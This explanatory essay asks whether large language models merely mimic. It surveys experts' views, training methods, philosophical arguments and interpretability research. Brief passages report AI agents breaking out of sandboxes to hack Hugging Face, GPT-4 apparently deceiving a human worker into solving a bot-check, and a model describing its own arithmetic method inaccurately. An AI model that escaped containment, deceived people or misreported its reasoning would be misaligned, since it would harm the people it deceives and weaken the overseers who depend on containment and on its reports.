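# Are large language models a parlour trick, and would dangerous AI come from a different lineage?

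## What is in dispute, and what is a large language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a system of adjustable numbers loosely inspired by brain cells. It learns first to predict the next piece of a text and then, in most cases, to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Leading researchers disagree about how intelligent LLMs are, and about whether they or their successors could one day escape human control. One popular view is that chatbots are a clever trick with words, and that any machine able to overpower humanity will come from a different kind of AI.

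Four separate claims are packed into that view:

1. LLMs mimic and do not think.
2. They will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do.
3. So they are not dangerous.
4. The dangerous systems will belong to another lineage, a family of AI with a different design and a different way of learning.

Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the rest, though people often assume it does. A program that perfectly imitated a burglar would open the same locks as a burglar, so imitation can still be dangerous. A technology can stall well short of AGI and still do harm, and its successor might turn out to be powerful but safe.

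The journalist Kelsey Piper complains in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that newspapers and magazines mostly print the claim that LLMs mimic rather than think. Her example is Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that LLMs "do not think and feel but instead mimic and mirror". Bender (2026) makes a related complaint about AI in general, that protein folding, chess and chat look like the work of one flexible learner when a separate purpose-built system does each job.

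### AGI, superintelligence and lineage

Whether LLMs can lead to AGI depends partly on what counts as AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes requires a system that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), considers models that beat human experts at most or all economically useful cognitive tasks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, talks of human-level intelligence, which for him includes dealing with the physical world. At a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*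 (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. A machine that could do any desk job but no housework would therefore meet Carlini's standard but not LeCun's.

Superintelligence is AI much better than people at essentially all intellectual work. Byrnes's definition also requires it to figure things out faster than people do.

A lineage is a family of AI systems that share a training objective, an architecture (the layout of the network) and a way of learning. The blogger Scott Alexander compares AI systems to species that share ancestors, and draws their family tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). In his tree, neural networks appear in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) around 2010, the transformer design behind today's LLMs in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason in writing in 2024. Current chatbots all share a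 recent ancestor, but they share only a remote one with everything else descended from the 1967 networks. "Another lineage" can therefore mean a close relative of today's chatbots or something that branched off decades earlier, and people who use the phrase don't always specify which.

### Who holds which claims

LeCun fully accepts the second claim. He told students in Paris in September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He also comes close to accepting the mimicry claim. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that LLMs "fool us into thinking they are smart". In Seoul, he made an exception for mathematics and software, but he thinks current AI otherwise replays what humanity already knows,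 as 박 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026).

LeCun's reasons for calm rest only partly on the weakness of LLMs. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. This argument would apply to a capable system as much as a weak one. At Brown he conceded that an agent unable to predict the results of its actions "might be dangerous". He expects the next advance to come from world models, systems that predict what an action will do before they take it, and he thinks good engineering can keep them safe. So he agrees with the fourth claim that the advance will come from a different lineage, but disagrees that it will be dangerous.

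Byrnes makes the same forecast about LLMs and is frightened by it. He writes that they will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", though he grants that he could be wrong. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm like the human brain's, which he thinks will be far more prone to scheming than LLMs are. He calls the LLM era "a lesser problem". He also guesses that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence, so he counts himself in a small minority of those worried about AI.

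The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised LLMs for years. In *the last few months have been devastating* (2025), he called anyone who expects the current paradigm to be close to AGI "delusional", which is a weaker claim than saying it will never lead there. In December 2025 he told an audience that LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, as reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He still worries about their effects on bias, misinformation, copyright and education, and about the internet filling up with machine-made slop. He also thinks nobody can really align LLMs (make them reliably do what people intend), because they hallucinate even when developers tell them not to. For Marcus, the flaw that keeps LLMs from AGI, their lack of a proper model of the world, is also a source of the harm, whereas the popular view takes such flaws as a reason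 to think LLMs aren't dangerous.

Alexander rejects the mimicry claim but leaves the second claim open. He argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, that paradigm could arrive within years, so the need for one is not very reassuring.

The laboratories' positions are harder to determine from their own statements. In November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI could drive advances in AI training methods as early as 2027, and Meta's Alexandr Wang argued that models had largely overcome the intelligence barrier and would eventually automate research into their own development. As reported, neither flatly predicted that an LLM would become AGI. But Pachocki also proposed common capability limits that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor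 their models. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which makes sense only if he thinks better text prediction brings dangerous ability.

| | LLMs only mimic | LLMs will not lead to AGI | LLMs are not dangerous | The danger lies in another lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Largely, except in mathematics and software | Yes | Yes, given sound engineering | Another lineage, yes; danger, no |
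| Steven Byrnes | Finds them "very impressive" | Yes | No, but a lesser problem | Yes |
| Gary Marcus | Yes | Yes | No, they do harm now | AGI needs another approach, and alignment is unsolved |
| Scott Alexander | No | Open | Would not follow | Possible, and perhaps soon |
| Pachocki (OpenAI), Wang (Meta) | No, by implication | No, by implication | No | No, the worry is today's models as they improve |

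Some specialists don't commit to one position. Carlini once thought of LLMs as "fun toys" and publicly changed his mind. In March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, he believed that within five years LLMs might outperform experts at nearly everything or might only get cheaper and somewhat better, and that nobody had grounds to rule out either outcome.

### Building a text predictor

An LLM reads and writes tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

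*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

so a token whose score is higher by 1.1 is about three times as likely.

A doctor's note might begin "The farmer has a cough and a", much like an example in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026). A model might then give "fever" a probability of 0.60, "headache" 0.20 and "rash" 0.05, and share the remaining 0.15 among all other tokens (these numbers are invented). To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps.

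Training uses the same probabilities. The developers take a real text, hide what follows, and penalise the model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the note goes on with "fever", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If it goes on with "rash", the penalty is about 3.0. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the true token more probable. Perplexity, one of the measures on which Pachocki would base his limits, is the exponential of the average penalty, so lower is better. A model that gave 0.60 to one true token and 0.05 to the next has a perplexity of about 5.8 over the pair, as if it had been choosing each time among roughly six equally likely tokens.

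The network that computes the scores is nearly always a transformer or a close variant. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions, weighted by how relevant the network computes them to be. In "The farmer has a cough and a", for example, the final "a" can draw heavily on "cough". A second step then transforms each position's list on its own. After the last layer, the list at the final position yields the scores for the next token. Nobody writes rules of grammar or medicine into the network. Whatever it has learned of either is stored in its weights. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly had about 1.8 trillion weights, according to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024).

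Developers call this first stage pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) dates the era of pretraining to 2018–2023 and attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. This stage produces a base model, which few members of the public have ever used. Piper ran an old one, GPT-2, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with a made-up account of a president who resigned "under fire" and entered Congress in 1887. In ordinary text, a fragment like hers usually leads to more prose about the man, so the model produced that instead of an answer.

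### From predictor to assistant and agent

The next stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses, until it follows instructions such as "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 treated those words as more text to continue, and produced a rambling passage about a Mrs Taylor. Developers usually add reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. In the version that helped make ChatGPT a success, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make it more likely to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

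Human preferences are a poor guide to whether a proof is correct, so RL with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a test that a piece of code must pass. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to turn its V3 model into R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek gave V3 many hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever it did when it got one right, and less of whatever it did when it got one wrong. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, while a single right-or-wrong verdict may come after thousands of tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that the model therefore gets between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. Developers still use the method, and not only for mathematics. According to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay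 by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a supply chain of companies now builds practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

Models trained this way generally write out their reasoning before they answer. The network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and critics once thought this capped how many steps ahead it could reason. Writing out the steps gets around much of that limit, because the network does another round of calculation for every extra token and the model can read back the steps it has written.

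An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps. Piper had Claude modifying a video game while she worked on something else. When the game crashed, she told it that a screenshot was on her desktop, and it found the file, read the error message and fixed the fault. Agents also fail in ways that no human assistant would. Willison (2026) quotes a reviewer who asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 to make a new level for a game. The model managed a team of subordinate agents well, but stopped after two hours to ask which of two obscurely named video files a reviewing agent should write to. An agent's memory is mostly notes. As *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* points out, the model stops learning when training ends, before release.

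### What "just predicts the next word" leaves out

Piper argues that the phrase accurately describes base models but not the products people use. One of her readers objected that every LLM predicts next tokens at every stage, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that the base model already contains nearly all the information.

The reader is right that a 2026 system still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but the meaning of that number has changed. After pretraining, 0.60 for "fever" estimates how often human writers would continue the text that way. After reinforcement learning on checkable problems, it no longer estimates anyone's writing, because training has raised the probability of tokens that led to correct answers, whether or not a person would have written them. At this stage there is no hidden text for the model to match, so "predicts" is the wrong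 verb for what it learns to do.

The reader has the stronger case about where the ability comes from, at least for older models. Piper writes that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from work done after pretraining. But The New Atlantis reports that the base version of GPT-4 scored 90% on an advanced high-school economics exam, while the version tuned on human preferences scored 77%. Across a wide range of tests, the two scored about the same. That kind of tuning mostly changed the model's manner. The comparison predates RL with verifiable rewards, which aims to improve ability directly, so work after pretraining may well contribute more now. Pretraining must still matter, though, or OpenAI's chief scientist would hardly be proposing perplexity as the industry's common measure in late 2026.

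Even for a pure base model, the phrase "next-token predictor" doesn't tell us what kind of machinery the network developed to predict tokens. Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that next-token prediction is the task that shaped the network, much as survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, and that a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about survival or reproduction.

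## What does it mean to call a chatbot a parlour trick?

The charge that a talking computer is only a trick goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". He hoped readers would come to see his own program this way.

ELIZA works by keywords and templates. If a user types "It seems that you hate me", the program finds the keyword "you" and tries a template that matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template's rule then prints "What makes you think I", the third part, and "you", which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't use the meaning of "hate", so a made-up verb would work just as well. If ELIZA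 finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or brings back something from earlier in the conversation. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. ELIZA probably brought up the boyfriend only because no keyword matched, though the reply looks insightful.

Weizenbaum cast ELIZA as a psychotherapist because when a therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes she has a reason for asking, not that she knows nothing about boats. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that people confided in the program and wanted privacy to do it.

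Nobody can look at an LLM and think "I could have written that", because nobody wrote its rules. Anyone who calls it a trick therefore has to say what the trick is, and there are at least four candidates:

- It stores answers and looks them up.
- It uses only surface statistics, meaning which words tend to go with which.
- Its words have no connection to things. Philosophers call this connection grounding.
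- It has no intentions or experience.

ELIZA is more or less guilty on all four counts, which may be why people run them together.

### Stored answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation only by looking up its replies. English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. A large and clever team picks out all the strings in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores them. When someone types sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for the whole hour, but Block says it has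 "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any good joke it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

Block argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This idea descends from Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation. Block concludes that the capacity isn't enough, because how a system produces its replies also matters. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we learn nothing about his intelligence from them. Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent. If engineers built one with general methods of learning and solving problems, he would regard its intelligence as its own.

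The list would be absurdly long. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows about 100 sentences for the hour. That gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't bother him, since a machine that is merely logically possible is enough to refute a definition. But anyone who claims that a real chatbot is a lookup table needs the table to fit somewhere. Even if each of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion weights could somehow hold an entire conversation, together they would cover less than one in 10¹⁴⁸⁷ of the strings. Block describes his machine as substituting memory for intelligence. A system without room for all that memory has to make up the difference with something else.

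Block points out that most people ramble and lose attention in long conversations, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a smaller store of replies and some tricks like ELIZA's. LLMs also memorise some of their training text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites work that extracted personal information from a language model and found this easier to do with larger models.

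Researchers can test how much of a model's performance comes from storage by changing the numbers in a published problem it has solved. The model was reciting if it fails the altered problem, but not if it does just as well. Google's PaLM model, after extra training on technical text, passed a test of this kind in 2022. The distinction matters a great deal for capability, because a system that can only recite is useless when nobody has already written down the answer.

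### Surface statistics

A system could store few answers and still get by using statistics about which words tend to appear together. Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this charge its famous name when they called such a system a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They add that its text has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. The phrase therefore covers three of the four charges, and evidence against one does not refute the others.

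Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, still holds this view. She debated OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck on whether chatbots understand, at an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (Bender, 2026) offers "synthetic text extruding machine" as another name for the same thing.

Tests of the language models of the time gave good evidence for the charge. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) discusses BERT, a Google language model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added copies of the questions with one piece negated, so that tell-tale words no longer pointed to the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance. On another test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had been relying on words the two sentences shared.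 It did significantly worse than chance on examples researchers designed to defeat this shortcut.

The charge is weaker if an LLM's answers survive this sort of treatment, or if the network contains machinery that tracks what a text describes, which the next section covers. Relying on surface statistics, like relying on storage, would limit what a model can do, since shortcuts tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

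Critics often make the same charge by saying that LLMs are "just" pattern matchers or "just" autocomplete. These descriptions are true in a sense, since LLMs do match patterns and continue text. But "just" implies that a model can't infer a general rule, handle anything unlike its training text or produce anything new, and none of these limits follows from the descriptions. Addition is a pattern too, and a system that had learned it could do sums that nobody had ever written down.

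A more ambitious reply is that a good enough predictor must model whatever produces the text. For example, a model might have to complete "The sum of 4,817 and 2,966 is", where for simplicity the answer is a single token. A model that can predict only that a four-digit number comes next has to spread its probability over 9,000 candidates, so its training penalty is −ln(1/9,000), or about 9.1. A model that can add puts nearly all its probability on 7,783, and its penalty is close to zero. This sum has probably never appeared in the training text, so memorisation helps little, and training keeps pushing the weights towards a procedure that gives the same results as addition. The same pressure applies, though less neatly, to text that depends on how a disease progresses or on what a character in a novel knows.

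But "must" is too strong. Training favours anything that lowers the penalty on the training text, and a shortcut can lower it too. A network may also be too small to learn the rule, or may see too few examples. The argument is a good reason to expect that prediction can produce a model of what lies behind the words, but researchers have to check whether it has done so in a given LLM.

### Words and things

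Bender and Koller also argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. This argument doesn't depend on how any particular model performs. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, so text gives the model only one side of the relation.

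They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it repeats "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say at similar points in the conversation. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception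 if she survived long enough.

Block's machine passes its test by design, but the octopus fails, so Bender and Koller are predicting that a lack of grounding will eventually show up in behaviour. The prediction is testable, which is to their credit, and part of it has turned out wrong. They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, which in one attempt produced advice to punch the bear and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model, but larger models trained on the same task later did simple arithmetic.

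The octopus also had only two people's conversation to learn from, whereas an LLM trains on the writing of millions, including a great deal about what ropes can hold and when they snap. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text makes no difference. That seems right if the task is to pick a rope out of a pile without ever having seen one, but it is much less obvious if the task is to suggest a better catapult.

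Their argument covers only systems trained purely on predicting text. They allow that photographs could supply some grounding, and so could computer code paired with tests of its output, if the developers equip the learner to interpret the tests. Today's reinforcement learning on code uses automatic tests in roughly this way.

One way to test for grounding is to give a system a camera and a robot arm, ask it for the rope and see what it picks up. Repeated failure would support the charge, and reliable success, including with unfamiliar objects, would count against it. Grounding matters more to some capabilities than others. A model that cannot recognise a rope will be very bad at fetching one, but it may still be excellent at mathematics or software, where the objects it works with are themselves symbols.

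### Intentions and experience

The best-known argument that computers don't understand grants that they could pass every conversational test. Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in response to claims about a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If told that a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

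Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Without his knowledge, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he returns answers. In time the rules and his use of them become so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

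Searle's argument leaves more room for thinking machines than people often think. He says that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument more broadly, as an attempt to show that digital computers can never understand language or think. On either reading, the argument doesn't limit how well a computer can answer questions.

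The most familiar objection is the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, its defenders think the story focuses on the wrong agent. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors, so that the entire system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that he now contains a second system that understands Chinese without his knowing it. Searle thinks this begs the question, and that the same reasoning would credit his stomach with understanding, since a stomach can also be described as processing information. Neither side can easily persuade the other, because they agree about everything an observer could see.

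Searle deals with other replies in a similar way. If the computer sits inside a robot with a camera, he says, the man in the room still only shuffles symbols, some of which come from the camera. If the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, Searle replaces it with a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If a simulated brain doesn't understand, then neither does any other program, so the argument can't show that LLMs are a trick but the programs that come after them will understand.

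No conversation could settle whether Searle is right, because he assumes from the start that the machine can converse perfectly. Conversation can't settle whether a chatbot has experiences either. Its report that it feels something is weak evidence, because it learned from the writing of people who do feel things. Progress would probably require a theory of which physical processes produce minds.

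A text can be useful whether or not anyone intended to communicate something by it. A contributor to the Princeton digital humanities journal Startwords points out that historians already find meaning in nursery rhymes, ruins and political trends, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. An observer can also check for the part of intention that affects what a system can do. A system has that part if it keeps working towards a result and finds another route when someone blocks the first.

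In *Do As Do Does, Part Deux*, John Holbo (2023) asks when mimicking an agent amounts to being one. It does for some activities, such as chess, since anyone who can mimic a chess master is a chess master. He also grants that extinction by mindless mimicry would be no better than extinction on purpose. But he doubts that we can forecast a mimic's progress the way we would an agent's. If something makes small plans that succeed and is getting smarter fast, it will probably soon make big plans that succeed. That prediction doesn't automatically carry over to something that only seems to make small plans, which only seem to succeed, just as a painting of a clever child doesn't grow into a painting of a clever adult. Holbo suspected that GPT-4 only seemed to be planning in a famous story where it apparently tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. He thought it had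 only written a little drama in which the worker read a few lines.

One of his readers objected that an AI resembles the painter more than the painting, since it does make the things that look like plans. Holbo conceded that he needed to put his point more carefully. His distinction is still useful because it raises the question of whether the plans work. The child in the painting never gets anything done, whereas someone can carry out a chatbot's plan and see whether it works. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did get in. Whether success with small plans predicts success with large ones is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the machine feels or means anything.

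A system can lack grounding, experience and intentions in Searle's sense and still be effective. If people outside his Chinese room asked in Chinese how to pick a lock, he would hand back a good answer without knowing it was about locks, and they could use it to open one.

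## What happens inside a language model when it answers?

When a language model reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", anyone with a copy of its weights can record every number its layers compute. These numbers are the network's internal activity. They have no labels, and a single unit is typically involved in several unrelated tasks, so researchers need ways to find out what a pattern of activity represents and whether the network uses it.

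### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a fact off the internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chess-playing network keeps track of White's queen. They run it on thousands of games, record the activity at some layer, note whether the queen is still on the board, and train the probe to tell the two cases apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number *h* in the activity by a weight and adds up the results:

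score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

A positive score means the probe predicts that a queen is present. If the probe is right about games it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that information.

Two doubts remain. The first is that a powerful probe might compute the answer itself from the raw list of moves, rather than find it already computed in the network. Researchers trust linear probes more because they are too simple to do much of this. The second is that the network might carry information it never uses, just as engine noise indicates a car's speed but muffling it wouldn't slow the car.

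An intervention addresses the second doubt. Researchers change the activity while the model is running, perhaps by replacing the pattern for "queen present" with the one for "queen captured", and then let the remaining layers run. If the network uses the pattern, it should stop proposing queen moves. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the researchers predict a particular change. Random damage usually makes a network's output worse, and would rarely produce good moves for a board without the queen. Interventions can still mislead if researchers have to push the activity far outside its normal range to get an effect.

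### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) ran an early and influential experiment of this kind on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and when a player traps a row of enemy discs between two of their own, the trapped discs are flipped to the player's colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. The researchers trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, and it learned to continue games with legal moves at high accuracy. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because a game lasts up to sixty moves, and even five options per move would allow 5⁶⁰, or about 10⁴², possible games.

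Using probes, the researchers could read the position of the discs from the network's activity. When they edited the activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match, at least in some situations. This suggests that the network doesn't rely only on surface statistics, such as which squares tend to follow others.

Their best probes were non-linear, which left the first doubt open. Nanda and colleagues (2023) largely removed it in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The earlier probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Let *m* be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1, and a linear probe, which computes a weighted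 sum, cannot compute that product from *m* and *t*. A linear probe for "mine" works well, and adding a vector to the network's activity was enough to control its moves.

The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. Without using labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. Other researchers have found similar representations in networks that play chess, according to *MetaOthello* (2026).

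Researchers call such a representation an internal world model, meaning activity inside the model from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever the input describes. Unlike the world models LeCun proposes, it needn't predict the results of actions. Othello-GPT shows that training a model to predict the next token can produce an internal world model, but it can't show that a chatbot has one for a kitchen or a court case, because few things people write about can be worked out from the text as exactly as an Othello position can from the moves.

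### Intermediate steps and plans

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that their employer, Anthropic, had released to the public in October 2024. Because the model's units serve many functions at once, the researchers trained a more interpretable replacement for part of the network, using a method from another Anthropic paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement has 30 million features, each of which is usually inactive and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by intervening in the original model.

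Their simplest example is the Dallas question, which the model correctly answers with "Austin". The diagram showed the model reaching this answer in two steps, rather than recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't one. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

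A stored sentence about Dallas wouldn't turn into a correct answer about California. But the diagram also showed a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the model relied partly on a direct association.

The same model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers artificially activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed planned words in the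 rest, or the model may not always plan.

Some of the machinery doesn't depend on particular words. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found largely the same features active each time. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language, though they had to apply the change at about six times its natural strength. A system that only tracked which words appear together would be unlikely to share this step across languages.

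### Sums from rough rules

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a model has learned a rule, and the result is awkward for both sides. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, rather than by carrying the one as schoolchildren do. One route estimates the size of the answer, at somewhere near 92. The other uses only the final digits, applying a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, say, it has to be 95.

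The model therefore does use a stored table, but a small one that it can apply to many sums. There are 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99 and only 100 ways to pair their final digits. The model also uses the table outside ordinary sums. For the journal *Polymer*, adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication. When the model read a reference to volume 36 and was about to give the year as 1995, the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. The researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, and the predicted year became 1998.

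When asked how it had got 95, the model answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. It is therefore fair to call the explanation mimicry, but not the calculation, since no textbook teaches the model's method.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues describe language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. They labelled individual units by the rule each one follows. For example, they classify one unit as responding to results between 4 and 6, and it raises the scores of tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". No single unit of this kind can do arithmetic, but many together can raise the right answer's score above the others.

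The model calculates the answer instead of reciting it, but it doesn't use the general method that people learn at school. Carrying works on numbers of any length, whereas rules that cover particular ranges and endings should become unreliable on numbers unlike those in training. A bag of heuristics can still be sound within its range, as the example of 36 and 59 shows.

### Orbits without gravity

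A network can also predict well without learning the law behind what it predicts. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets. It predicted them very accurately, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

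The researchers gave the network a little information about a new but related task and looked at how it filled in the rest. Given a few examples of forces, the network didn't extrapolate to others the way it should have if it had organised its knowledge around Newton's law. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and the formula it found for the network's predicted forces made no physical sense.

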